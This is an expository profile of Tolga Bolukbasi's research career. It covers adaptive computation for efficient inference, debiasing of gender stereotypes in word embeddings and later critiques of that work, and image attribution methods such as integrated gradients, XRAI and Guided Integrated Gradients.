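# Tolga Bolukbasi: a research career from Boston University to Google DeepMind

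## Doctoral work at Boston University: spending less computation on easy examples (2014–2018)

Tolga Bolukbasi is a machine-learning researcher who has worked on how much computation models use, on gender bias in language data, and on methods for explaining what neural networks do. He completed his PhD at Boston University in 2018 under Venkatesh Saligrama, a professor of electrical and computer engineering, then joined Google and later worked at Google DeepMind. A 2016 paper on gender stereotypes in word embeddings brought him press attention while he was still a student, but most of his doctoral papers are about how to avoid using a lot of computation on inputs that need only a little.

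### Training, test time and budgets

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them according to its parameters and passes a new list to the next layer. In an image classifier, the first list holds pixel values and the last holds a probability for each possible label. During training, a program runs the network on labeled examples and measures the error with a loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the right answer. It then computes the gradient, which describes how the loss changes when each parameter changes slightly, and adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss. An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a word, sentence or other input, so that similar items lie close together.

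After training, which happens once, a model is run on new inputs such as photographs or sentences. This stage is called test time, and it requires computation for every input.

Saligrama's group was already working on budgeted learning before Bolukbasi's first paper. Saligrama lists it among the themes on the group's page, and the alumni include Kirill Trapeznikov (PhD 2013), whose topic was machine learning on a budget, and Joseph Wang, a postdoctoral associate from 2014 to 2016 who then went to Amazon. Much of the group's early work concerned sensor selection, in which a system has a limited budget for measurements and must choose which ones to take for each object. Two other collaborators, Ofer Dekel and Kai-Wei Chang, came from Microsoft Research, and Chang later moved to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Bolukbasi describes the main focus of his doctorate as "machine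 learning with natural trade-offs", and he names the trade-off between cost and quality first.

### Choosing among finished models (2014)

The earliest paper listed under Bolukbasi's name in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, is *Model Selection by Linear Programming* (2014), written with colleagues, with Wang as first author and Bolukbasi as second. Their method takes a set of trained models that require different amounts of computation and places them at the leaves of a binary tree. At each fork, a decision function uses the features computed so far to choose a branch, until the input reaches a leaf and the model there makes the prediction. The penalty for ending at a leaf is that model's loss plus a constant, α, times the computation needed for its features. A higher α gives a tree that uses less computation but is less accurate.

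Training all the forks together is hard. Whether an input reaches a given leaf depends on a product of yes-or-no decisions, and the usual way of smoothing such products leaves a non-convex problem, in which a search can stop at a solution that is merely better than its neighbors. Wang and colleagues removed the products by rewriting the tree's penalty in terms of savings. A leaf's savings are the gap between the worst possible penalty and the penalty for ending there, so a fork that sends an input left forfeits the savings of every leaf on the right. They showed that the penalty for the whole tree equals a constant plus the largest of several weighted sums of decisions, one for each leaf, with forfeited savings as the weights. They then replaced each yes-or-no step with a hinge, a bent line that bounds the step from above. This gave them a linear program, which standard software solves to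 a global optimum. That optimum is for the bound, and the original penalty may have a slightly different one.

They tried this on 6,877 handwritten words, with one model that used raw pixels and two that added either a coarser or a finer summary of edge directions. The tree reached its best accuracy at about a third of the maximum feature budget. A cascade, which runs through the models in a fixed order from least to most computation, needed far more because it had to compute the coarse summary before the fine one. In a second experiment, on recognizing outdoor scenes, the budget was money because the features were descriptions, such as "camping", that paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had supplied. For a 1% loss of accuracy, the learned policy saved 27% of the cost, against 12% for an earlier adaptive method and 6% for buying a fixed set of descriptions. At a 2% loss, the earlier method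 saved as much as the learned policy.

### Adaptive neural networks (2017)

By 2017 the models worth considering were deep neural networks, which differed widely in how much computation they needed. *Adaptive Neural Networks for Efficient Inference* (2017), which Bolukbasi wrote as first author with Wang, Dekel and Saligrama, gives an example from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. ResNet152, a network of 152 layers, beat the older GoogLeNet by 4.4% in top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true label is among the network's five best guesses, but ran about 14 times slower. The paper's method leaves existing networks unchanged and varies how much of them runs on each image.

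They reduced the computation spent on easy images in two ways. With early exits, a small classifier attached to a middle layer of a network can label an image, so the remaining layers never run. With network selection, an image starts in a network that needs little computation and moves to a more demanding one only if needed. In both methods, a learned rule called an exit policy decides for each image whether to accept the early prediction or continue to one that takes more computation.

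The aim is to minimize average time while keeping the average added error under a limit B:

$$\min_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}\big[T_\gamma(x)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\big(L(\hat y_\gamma(x),y)-L(\hat y(x),y)\big)_+\big]\le B$$

Here $T_\gamma(x)$ is the time that image x takes under the policies γ, $\hat y_\gamma(x)$ is the label it receives, $\hat y(x)$ is the label from the full network, and y is the true label. The loss L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, though the formula printed in the paper has these reversed, evidently by mistake. The small plus sign turns negative values into zero. An early exit therefore counts as an error only if it is wrong and the full network would have been right, and it gets no credit for being right where the full network would have been wrong.

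Training replaces the limit B with a penalty λ for each added error, expressed in units of time. With one exit, the loss from leaving is t, the time spent up to the exit, plus λ if the early label adds an error. The loss from continuing is T, the time of the full network. The right decision for each training image is the one with the smaller loss. The problem becomes weighted binary classification: a program learns to sort images into "exit" and "continue", and each mistake is weighted by the difference between the two losses, $|T-t-\lambda a|$, where a is 1 if leaving adds an error and 0 if it doesn't.

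Suppose the full network takes 10 ms, the exit comes at 6 ms, and an added error costs 20 ms.

- The early answer is right. Leaving costs 6 and continuing costs 10, so the image should exit, with weight 4.
- The early answer is wrong and the full network is right. Leaving costs 6 + 20 = 26 against 10, so the image should continue, with weight 16.
- Both are wrong. The image should exit, again with weight 4, because the extra layers would buy nothing.

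A mistaken exit counts four times as much as a missed one, so the best policy is to exit only when the chance of an added error is below one in five.

With several exits, continuing no longer takes a fixed time T, because the image may leave at a later exit. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore train from the last decision backwards, fitting the deepest policy first and then freezing it. Every training image then has a known time and a known label for the rest of its route, and they use these to evaluate continuing when they fit the preceding policy. The options at each point include the constant rule "always continue", which takes no time to evaluate, so training can discard an exit that isn't worth the time it takes to evaluate. Network selection works the same way, except that the policy after the first network can stop, go to the middle network, or jump straight to the one that needs the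 most computation.

At test time the true label is unavailable, so the policy predicts from the outputs so far whether more computation will help. The most useful input for this was the entropy of the network's prediction, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of label i. Entropy is close to zero when one label has nearly all the probability, and high when the probability is spread across many labels. A simple linear rule that included entropy clearly outperformed more complex rules that used the network's internal values but not entropy.

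#### What the ImageNet tests found

For network selection, Bolukbasi and his co-authors used ready-made copies of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet50, which require increasing amounts of computation, and tested on 50,000 ImageNet images. They timed the runs on a single graphics card and included the overhead of the policies. The adaptive system ran 2.8 times as fast as ResNet50 alone with a 1% loss in top-5 accuracy, and 1.9 times as fast with no loss. At both low and high budgets, it matched a "soft oracle", a reference policy that has the true labels but must also run AlexNet on every image.

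Running every image through AlexNet first matters when computing time is limited. The method therefore needs models that differ widely in running time. AlexNet took about 0.2 ms per image and GoogLeNet about 0.7 ms. Even when nearly half the images could stop at AlexNet with little loss of accuracy, the average time was roughly 0.65 ms, barely less than running every image through GoogLeNet.

Early exits inside one network gave much smaller speed-ups. The speed-ups below are for the learned policy relative to a "uniform" policy that does not adapt to the image.

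| Network and policy | Speed-up for a 1% loss of top-5 accuracy | For a 2% loss | For a 5% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, learned policy | 9% | 22% | 33% |
| GoogLeNet, uniform policy | 2% | 9% | 20% |
| ResNet50, learned policy | 8% | 18% | 22% |
| ResNet50, uniform policy | 1% | 12% | 10% |

Oddly, the uniform policy on ResNet50 gets slower as the tolerance loosens from 2% to 5%. The stricter setting would also meet the looser tolerance, so small differences in these numbers probably don't mean much. Bolukbasi and his coauthors give a plausible explanation for the general pattern. Within one architecture, accuracy rises fairly steadily with each extra millisecond, but between architectures the last few points of accuracy take far more time than the first. That leaves less wasted computation to remove inside a single network.

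All three networks put the true label among their top five guesses for 77% of the images, and all three failed on another 5%, so running anything after AlexNet was a waste of time for 82% of the images. On the stricter top-1 measure, which counts only the best guess, the shares were 50% and 18%. The same breakdown suggests why entropy works as a signal. On the top-5 measure, GoogLeNet or ResNet50 correctly classified 15.1% of the images after AlexNet had failed. That is three quarters of AlexNet's failures, so an image with a doubtful AlexNet prediction is usually worth sending to another network. On top-1, though, the later networks corrected only about 58% of the failures, so a good many doubtful images go on to the expensive network without any benefit.

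Bolukbasi and his coauthors caution that they trained the policies on the same images as the networks. Networks make far fewer mistakes on images they were trained on, and the largest make almost none, so the policy overestimates ResNet50's accuracy and sends it too many images. Policies trained on held-out images generally did better, but the researchers reused the training set because holding some of it back would have made the networks less accurate. The reported speed-ups are therefore, if anything, too low.

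Early exits existed before 2017. Laskaridis, Kouris and Lane's 2021 survey, *Adaptive Inference through Early-Exit Networks*, traces the idea to work such as BranchyNet (2016), in which an image exits once its entropy crosses a fixed threshold. The survey does not cite the Boston paper. It reports two common complaints about confidence rules, that someone has to set the threshold by hand and that deep networks are often overconfident. The policy of Bolukbasi and colleagues addresses the first, since the threshold follows from stated weights on time and error. It does little about overconfidence, which also explains the trouble with reused training images.

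### Spending the budget word by word

Two papers with Chang applied the idea to language, where the policy can spend more computation on some parts of an input than on others. *Resource Constrained Structured Prediction* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), on which Bolukbasi was first author, addresses problems whose output has many linked parts. It appeared at the AAAI conference in 2017. Its main example is dependency parsing, which means finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on. Scoring the possible links took 165 microseconds per word using parts of speech alone, and 275 using the words themselves and their neighbors as well. The policy selects in advance which words get the slower scoring.

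Training the policy requires a good allocation of features for every training sentence, and the number of possible allocations doubles with each word. Bolukbasi and his coauthors therefore use a greedy search instead of trying them all. The search starts with features that are quick to compute for every word, repeatedly switches whichever word helps most to slower features, and keeps the best allocation it finds. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English, accuracy hardly changed when the parser used only half of the slower features. The policy used them near the root of the sentence, on the main verb, its subject and its object, and used the quicker features for adjectives and articles.

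The headline result, a parser 2.9 times faster for a 1% loss of accuracy, includes the effect of a filter, borrowed from earlier parsers, that discards links of implausible length. Assembling the final tree adds 75 microseconds per word, so even a parser that used only features that are quick to compute would need 240 microseconds per word, compared with 350 for the full parser. The policy alone therefore can't make the parser more than about 1.5 times faster. Much of the reported speedup must come from the filter, which Bolukbasi and his coauthors rightly left out when they compared policies.

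The approach that worked so well on ImageNet did badly as a baseline in the same experiments. This baseline parsed each sentence using less computation, checked the parser's confidence, and parsed again with full features if confidence was low. It did worse than assigning the computationally heavy features at random, because the second parse used up the savings. Trying the lighter option first is a poor strategy when it takes more than half as much computation as the heavier one.

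*Robust Text Classifier on Test-Time Budgets* (2018), which the EMNLP conference published in 2019, presents a method that speeds up text classification by deleting words that look irrelevant. Md Rizwan Parvez of UCLA led the team of four, with Bolukbasi as second author. A selector that needs very little computation removes the words, in one version by scoring each word's embedding, and the classifier processes the rest. Classifiers trained on whole sentences perform poorly on such fragments, so the team ran selectors of varying strictness over the training texts and trained one classifier on all the resulting versions together.

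On Yelp reviews, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 59.7% with the selector alone, but only to 64.8% with the mixed training. Both versions ran 1.6 times faster than the original. On film reviews and news articles, accuracy rose by about a percentage point, but the model ran only 1.2 to 1.3 times faster.

### Cheap and costly language models

Companies and researchers who run large language models now face the choice that Bolukbasi's group studied, with a small and a large language model in place of AlexNet and ResNet50. In a design similar to the group's, a system calls the small model first and passes the question to the large one if the answer looks doubtful. The recent work has its own origins, and *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) credits FrugalGPT, a system that learns confidence thresholds for a set of commercial models, with making such cascades popular.

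Judging which answers are doubtful has become harder with language models. An image classifier produces one list of probabilities over the possible labels, but a language model produces one for every token (a word or piece of a word), and those probabilities reflect how predictable the wording is as well as whether the answer is right. *Translate Smart, not Hard* (2025) tested a pair of translation models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Sending the large model the sentences to which the small model gave low probability worked about as well as choosing sentences at random. Choosing them with a separate model that estimates translation quality worked much better, and the pair matched the large model while using it for only 50% to 60% of the sentences. On synthetic arithmetic problems, *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* found that token confidence did worse than chance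 in four independent measurements, so a cascade that relied on it would have passed on the wrong questions.

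## Gender bias in word embeddings: the 2016 paper and its critics (2016–2019 and after)

Bolukbasi's best-known paper, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), is about gender stereotypes in word embeddings. He was first author, and wrote it with Saligrama and with Kai-Wei Chang, James Zou and Adam Kalai, who were then at Microsoft Research New England. They presented it that December at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They credited Ben Schmidt with finding the same problem independently. In a 2015 blog post, Schmidt had proposed removing gender from an embedding altogether by deleting one gender dimension for each pair of gendered words. Bolukbasi and his coauthors wanted to keep gender where it is part of a word's definition, as in "queen" or "father", and remove it everywhere else.

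The five researchers worried about bias in programs built on embeddings. They gave the hypothetical example of a search engine that uses an embedding to match a query about computer science doctoral students with a university's student pages. Because computer science terms lie closer to male names in the embedding, John's page would rank above Mary's even if the two were otherwise identical. In a companion workshop paper, *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2016), they said they did not know whether any mainstream search engine used embeddings.

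### Analogies as arithmetic

The study's main embedding, trained on Google News articles, represents each word as a vector of 300 numbers. The researchers scaled every vector to length 1, so the similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. To solve "man is to king as woman is to x", a program computes king − man + woman and finds the nearest word, which is "queen". The same arithmetic with "computer programmer" in place of "king" gives "homemaker".

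In that procedure a person has to pick three words, and may pick them to get a shocking answer. The team therefore fixed only "she" and "he" and scored every possible pair of other words, x and y:

$$S(x,y)=\begin{cases}\cos(\vec{she}-\vec{he},\ \vec x-\vec y) & \text{if } \lVert \vec x-\vec y\rVert\le\delta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A pair scores highly if the step from y to x is nearly parallel to the step from "he" to "she". The threshold δ is set to 1, which limits pairs to words within 60 degrees of each other. Without it, "her" would be the best partner for almost any word.

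Bolukbasi and his co-authors kept 26,377 common lower-case words and phrases, and ten crowd-workers in the United States judged each of the 150 top-scoring pairs. The workers rated 72 pairs as gender-appropriate, such as queen–king, and 29 as stereotyped, such as sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon. The paper's text sets the threshold at five votes out of ten, but the ratings in its appendix produce these counts only with a threshold of six. For the workshop paper, they generated 1,000 pairs, and 21% of the judgments were "stereotype". All ten workers judged surgeon–nurse, Hummer–minivan and alcoholism–eating disorders to be stereotypes. Another 32% of the judgments were "nonsensical", so the rule also produces many pairs that aren't real analogies.

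In a simpler test without analogies, the researchers measured how far each occupation lies toward "she" or "he" and compared the result with crowd ratings of how stereotyped the occupation is. The rank correlation was 0.51, which they called strong, though "moderate" would be fairer. The occupation scores also agreed closely (0.81) with those from GloVe, an embedding trained on web pages with a different algorithm, so the pattern was not limited to Google News.

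### The gender direction and two measures of bias

The difference between one pair of words is a noisy measure of gender, because words like "man" have other uses, in this case as a verb and an exclamation. The researchers took ten pairs, including she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John, and computed the principal component of their differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. It accounted for most of the variation, and they called it the gender direction, g.

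Direct bias, D, is the average overlap between g and the words that ought to be neutral, numbered here from 1 to n:

$$D=\frac{|\cos(w_1,g)|^c+|\cos(w_2,g)|^c+\dots+|\cos(w_n,g)|^c}{n}$$

The exponent c sets the strictness. At c = 0, any overlap counts in full, and at c = 1, it counts in proportion to its size. For 327 occupations with c = 1, the result was 0.08.

Indirect bias concerns two neutral words that are similar partly because both lean toward the same gender. Write $w_\perp$ for what is left of a word's vector after subtracting its component along g. The measure is the share of the similarity that disappears when gender does:

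$$\beta(w,v)=\frac{w\cdot v-\dfrac{w_\perp\cdot v_\perp}{\lVert w_\perp\rVert\,\lVert v_\perp\rVert}}{w\cdot v}$$

"Receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", and by this measure gender accounts for 67% of its similarity to "softball". The figure for "pitcher" and "softball" is −1%, as one would hope, since pitchers play softball.

### Hard and soft debiasing

Hard debiasing needs a list of words that may keep their gender. The team used dictionary definitions to choose 218 such words and treated all others as neutral. They trained a classifier on that list to extend it to 6,449 words for the full embedding of three million entries.

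The method then has two steps, illustrated here in two dimensions. The first coordinate is gender, and the word vectors are (0.6, 0.8) for nurse, (0.8, 0.6) for female and (−0.6, 0.8) for male. Nurse's similarity is 0.96 to female and 0.28 to male.

The "neutralize" step sets the gender coordinate of every neutral word to zero and rescales the vector to length 1, so nurse becomes (0, 1). This step alone does not make nurse equally similar to both gendered words. Its similarity is 0.6 to female and 0.8 to male, because those two words also differ in the second coordinate.

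The "equalize" step deals with that. It takes the average μ of the pair, here (0.1, 0.7), and keeps only the part outside the gender direction, ν = (0, 0.7). Each word of the pair then becomes

$$\vec w=\nu+\sqrt{1-\lVert\nu\rVert^2}\ \frac{\vec w_B-\mu_B}{\lVert\vec w_B-\mu_B\rVert}$$

where the subscript B marks the component along the gender direction. Female moves to about (0.71, 0.70) and male to (−0.71, 0.70), and nurse's similarity to each is 0.70. Subtracting $\mu_B$ looks fussy, but in the Google News embedding "male" actually falls on the female side of the gender direction, perhaps because of phrases like "male nurse". Without the subtraction, "male" and "female" would end up with the same vector.

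Equalizing also erases some useful differences. One can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" it, and a language program may need to know that. Soft debiasing is a compromise for such cases. It applies one linear transformation T to all the words, chosen to minimize

$$\lVert (TW)^{\top}(TW)-W^{\top}W\rVert_F^2+\lambda\,\lVert (TN)^{\top}(TB)\rVert_F^2$$

Here W holds all the word vectors, N the neutral ones and B the gender direction. The first term penalizes changes in the similarities between words, and the second penalizes any gender left in the neutral words. A very large λ removes gender from the neutral words completely, as the neutralize step does, but the team used λ = 0.2.

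#### Results after debiasing

After hard debiasing, the share of stereotyped pairs among the top 150 fell from 19% to 6%. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to x" changed from "nurse" to "physician", while appropriate pairs such as ovarian cancer–prostate cancer remained. Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality barely changed. Soft debiasing removed fewer stereotypes, but a version of it in the workshop paper cut the variance of 88 held-out stereotyped words along the he–she line from 0.02 to 0.001 and left other words almost unchanged.

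The fall to 6% is weaker evidence than it looks, because hard debiasing guaranteed much of the improvement that the crowd-workers measured. It removes any difference between two neutral words along the gender direction, so every such pair scores zero. Any pair that still ranks must contain a word from the exempt list, as all nine surviving stereotypes do, including hostess–bartender and ballerina–dancer.

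The paper gives one example of reducing indirect bias. In the new embeddings, "receptionist" and "waitress" moved away from the softball end of the softball–football line, while "infielder" and "major leaguer" moved closer to it. The researchers acknowledge that they had no ground truth to check this against. They also had not tested the embeddings in any application, but the abstract ends by saying that applications can use them "without amplifying gender bias".

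### Press and a public tutorial

The press covered the work months before the conference. In KBIA's *He's Brilliant, She's Lovely*, a public-radio story from August 2016, Kalai described an embedding as "kind of like a dictionary for a computer". In Boston University's *Is Your Computer Sexist?*, Saligrama explained that the algorithm only registers which words occur together, so it learns any bias in the text. He and Bolukbasi had begun to look at racial bias in the same news articles. The paper already includes an example. When occupations are placed on a line from "minorities" to "whites", those at one end include butler and footballer, and those at the other include lawyer and legislator.

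Chang, Bolukbasi and Saligrama's *Hands-on Tutorial* (2018) taught the method at the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, where participants used short Python programs to explore the biases in an embedding. The code was public, so critics could easily test the method.

### Bias that survives among the neighbors

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) praised the 2016 paper and agreed that its method perfectly removes the gender direction from neutral words. They objected that this direction is only an indicator of bias. After debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

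The 2016 paper's figures suggest that deleting the gender component leaves close neighbors where they were because it contributes so little to their similarity. Occupations have an average gender component of 0.08, and for two occupations with that value, gender adds only 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 to the similarity. The quality scores held up for the same reason.

Gonen and Goldberg took the words most biased toward "he" or "she" in the original embedding and tested whether those biases could still be recovered after hard debiasing.

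| Test | Before debiasing | After hard debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters: agreement with gender | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Classifier trained on 1,000 biased words: accuracy on 4,000 others | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Correlation between a profession's original bias and its number of male-leaning neighbors | 0.747 | 0.606 |

Not all of this is stereotype, since the most female-leaning "neutral" words included "breastfeeding", "bra" and "mums", which are related in meaning. That objection applies less to the row on professions, where most of the correlation also remains.

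The 2016 paper had already named this problem indirect bias, given a formula for it and listed reducing it as a goal. Gonen and Goldberg reply in a footnote that the paper never measures how widespread such bias is and has no method aimed at it. They are right, since its evidence was a single line between the words for two sports. They add that analogies are "party tricks" and that harm in practice would more likely come from something like a résumé classifier that learns from one stereotyped word to favor others like it.

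### How much of the bias came from the analogy method

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, criticized the analogies themselves. Standard analogy programs exclude any word that appears in the question, so they cannot complete "man is to doctor as woman is to x" with "doctor", however unbiased the embedding. When Nissim and colleagues removed this restriction, the standard arithmetic returned "doctor", and for the analogy in the 2016 paper's title it returned "computer programmer".

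They also point out that the title analogy came from the standard arithmetic. The paper's own scoring rule could not have produced it, because "computer programmer" ranks 57,255th in frequency and the team had kept only words from the 50,000 most frequent.

This is a good reason to stop quoting the title as a finding, but the answer "doctor" isn't evidence of fairness either. Without the restriction, accuracy on a standard set of analogies falls from 74% to 21%. This is mostly because the program returns a word from the question, as in "man is to king as woman is to king", since the nearest vector is usually the one it started from. The appendix to the 2016 paper gives this as the reason for the restriction.

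The scoring rule also has a weakness, because its results depend on settings that nobody can check against correct answers. With the original vocabulary, "man is to doctor as woman is to x" gives "doctors" at a threshold of 0.8, "nurse" at 0.9 and "midwife" at 1.0. With 100,000 words or more, it gives "gynecologist" at all three. But for "he" and "she", the rule returned "nurse" with and without the restrictions. Nissim and colleagues accept that the rule leaves less to the researcher's choice than the usual queries, and that embeddings contain human biases. The central finding of 2016 stands because the occupation scores don't depend on analogies.

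### What debiasing does to a classifier

Bolukbasi, by then at Google, helped run the test that the 2016 paper lacked. In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019), Flavien Prost, Nithum Thain and Bolukbasi built a neural network that predicts a person's occupation from a short biography. They used 397,340 biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. Prost and Thain contributed equally, and Bolukbasi was third author.

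They measured unfairness by the true-positive gap. For each occupation, such as surgeon, they took the difference between the share of women the classifier labels correctly and the share of men it labels correctly, then averaged these differences over all occupations. They compared four versions of the input. One, strong debiasing, drops the list of exempt words and removes the gender direction from the whole vocabulary, so "he" and "she" end up with the same vector. Afterwards they trained a second, simple classifier to guess each person's gender from the network's internal values.

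| Input | Accuracy on occupations | True-positive gap | Accuracy of the gender guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 81.8% | 9.1 points | 86% |
| Gendered words deleted from the text | 80.4% | 7.0 points | 68% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7% | 11.9 points | 88% |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 6.9 points | 66% |

Hard debiasing made the classifier less fair than it was with the original embedding. Prost and colleagues attribute this to the gendered words, such as "he" and "she", that the method exempts. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and in the original embedding their small, erratic gender components obscure the clear signal from the gendered words. Hard debiasing removes those components but keeps the gendered words' signal, which makes it easier for the network to distinguish men's biographies from women's.

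Strong debiasing worked about as well as deleting the gendered words and reduced accuracy almost not at all. It is also close to what Schmidt had wanted in 2015. Guesses of gender were right 66% of the time, compared with about 63%, by the dataset's counts, for always guessing the more common gender in each person's occupation. Little information about gender was left beyond what the occupation reveals. Even so, three quarters of the original gap remained.

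Prost and colleagues also tested the two steps of strong debiasing separately. Equalizing alone reduced the gap to 8.0 points. Deleting the gender direction from every word without equalizing raised it to 10.3, which is higher than with no debiasing. "He" and "she" evidently differ in more than one direction, and a network can use the others. This is close to Gonen and Goldberg's point, and Bolukbasi, one of the method's inventors, co-wrote the paper. The experiment covers one dataset and one kind of network, and Prost and colleagues wanted to repeat it on others.

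### From word vectors to language models

Newer models compute a separate vector for a word in each sentence, and Nissim and colleagues noted in 2019 that researchers had already stopped using analogies to look for bias in these models. In July 2026, Open Magazine's *AI Isn’t Neutral* reported a warning from UN Women that AI models repeat familiar stereotypes, linking women with home and caregiving, and men with leadership and careers.

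Researchers can now test a language model for gender bias by asking it questions in plain words. For *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), they told models that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and asked which was more likely to be a doctor. In another prompt, they asked the models to rate how accurate and how fair it was for someone else to say that the woman was less likely to be a doctor. Together, the two prompts can show whether a model makes the stereotyped judgment itself but condemns another person for making it.

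## Explaining neural networks at Google: image attribution and the BERT illusion (2018–2022)

At Google, Bolukbasi worked mostly on explaining what trained models do. Saligrama's undated alumni list has him as an applied research scientist at Google Brain, then one of the company's AI research groups. Bolukbasi's own page, also undated, lists him as a senior researcher and software engineer on the People + AI Research (PAIR) team in Google Research, based in Boston. He had joined Google by June 2019, when he and three Google colleagues released a paper on explaining image classifiers.

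Bolukbasi's publication list in dblp shows that he regularly worked with Andrei Kapishnikov and Michael Terry on images. James Wexler and Ian Tenney led the work on software tools, and Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg co-authored several projects with him, including the 2021 paper on the language model BERT.

### Integrated gradients

Feature attribution means scoring how much each part of an input, such as a pixel or word, contributed to a model's output. The gradient of the output with respect to each pixel is a natural score, but it fails where the output has leveled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single input, x. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero even though the output depends only on x.

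Their method, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, usually a black image. It moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$IG_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here F is the model's output, i indexes the pixels, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The attributions always add up to F's value at the input minus its value at the baseline, a property called completeness.

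Sundararajan and his co-authors also argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness under other sets of conditions.

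### XRAI: scoring regions instead of pixels

Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how the method divides it among the pixels. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) showed this in *XRAI* with an artificial two-pixel image. The output reached 1 only when both pixels had the value 127, so both were equally important. Integrated gradients got the sum right but sometimes gave one pixel nothing, because the result also depended on how the function behaved far from the input, along the path from the baseline.

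XRAI, on which Kapishnikov and Bolukbasi contributed equally, therefore scores regions. It first computes integrated gradients from a black baseline and a white one. With only the black baseline, a black pixel's attribution is exactly zero, since $x_i-x_i'$ is zero, and the middle of a black beetle disappears from the explanation. XRAI then divides the image into overlapping segments at six scales. Starting from an empty mask, it repeatedly adds the segment with the highest attribution per unit of area, so the order of addition ranks the segments by importance. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the dog lowers the score for "cat". Its pixels have positive and negative attributions that sum to a negative number, so XRAI adds the dog's segments late. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls XRAI an aggregation layer over integrated gradients, which is fair, though the second baseline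 also changes the attributions themselves.

To test the method, the team blurred each image, sharpened the regions ranked as most important, and gave the result to the classifier. If the ranking is good, the classifier should return to its original prediction after only a little sharpening. They plotted the classifier's performance against the file size of the compressed image, a rough measure of how much information it contains, and calculated the area under the curve.

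| Network and measure | XRAI | GradCAM | Integrated gradients, black baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, confidence | 0.749 | 0.760 | 0.515 |
| ResNet50, accuracy | 0.728 | 0.727 | 0.527 |
| Inception, confidence | 0.720 | 0.703 | 0.530 |
| Inception, accuracy | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.576 |

XRAI is far better than plain integrated gradients, but about as good as GradCAM, an older method that produces smooth, coarse maps from a late layer of the network. According to a caption in the paper, XRAI outperforms all other methods, but GradCAM did better in one of the four comparisons. XRAI had a clearer lead at locating the labeled object, scoring 0.836 to GradCAM's 0.742. However, maps score higher on that test for covering the object, and a classifier may also rely on the background. Sundararajan and his co-authors had made this point in 2017, using the example of a butterfly on a leaf.

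### Guided Integrated Gradients: changing the path

XRAI averages out noisy pixels after the fact. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021), on which Bolukbasi was the last of six authors, tried to prevent some of the noise. The paper found that the straight path often crosses areas where the output is very sensitive to irrelevant pixels. These large gradients tend to point the same way from one step to the next, so they accumulate instead of canceling.

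The guided method begins at the same baseline, but at each step it changes only the 10% of pixels with the smallest gradients, in absolute value, among those that have not yet reached their final brightness. The pixels to which the model is most sensitive therefore change later, when their gradients may have shrunk. Completeness still holds. The path can stray far from the straight line, through images unlike any in the model's training data, so the team also tried forcing it back to the line at regular points, called anchors.

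One of their tests, which required no human judgment of what matters in a picture, followed closed paths from an image through two random points and back. They argued that every pixel's true attribution over a closed path must be zero, because each path has a reverse that cancels it. Over 10,000 paths, the guided method's mean squared error was 19%, 24% and 28% of the original method's on the three networks they tried.

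They also measured how well the maps matched areas that people had marked, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the retina scans, they explained the predictions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease.

| Method | ImageNet (Inception) | Open Images | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Guided, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
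| Guided, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
| GradCAM | 0.761 | 0.474 | 0.837 |
| XRAI with integrated gradients | 0.765 | 0.631 | 0.793 |
| XRAI with guided, 20 anchors | 0.819 | 0.719 | 0.831 |

Without anchors, the method did worse on the retina scans than a simple edge detector, which scored 0.643. The researchers suggest 20 anchors as a default, but they chose that number after seeing these results. The retina test also had only 165 images. The improvement on ordinary photographs is more convincing because it appears on several networks and remains when the method is combined with XRAI.

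### Comparing models and probing them by hand

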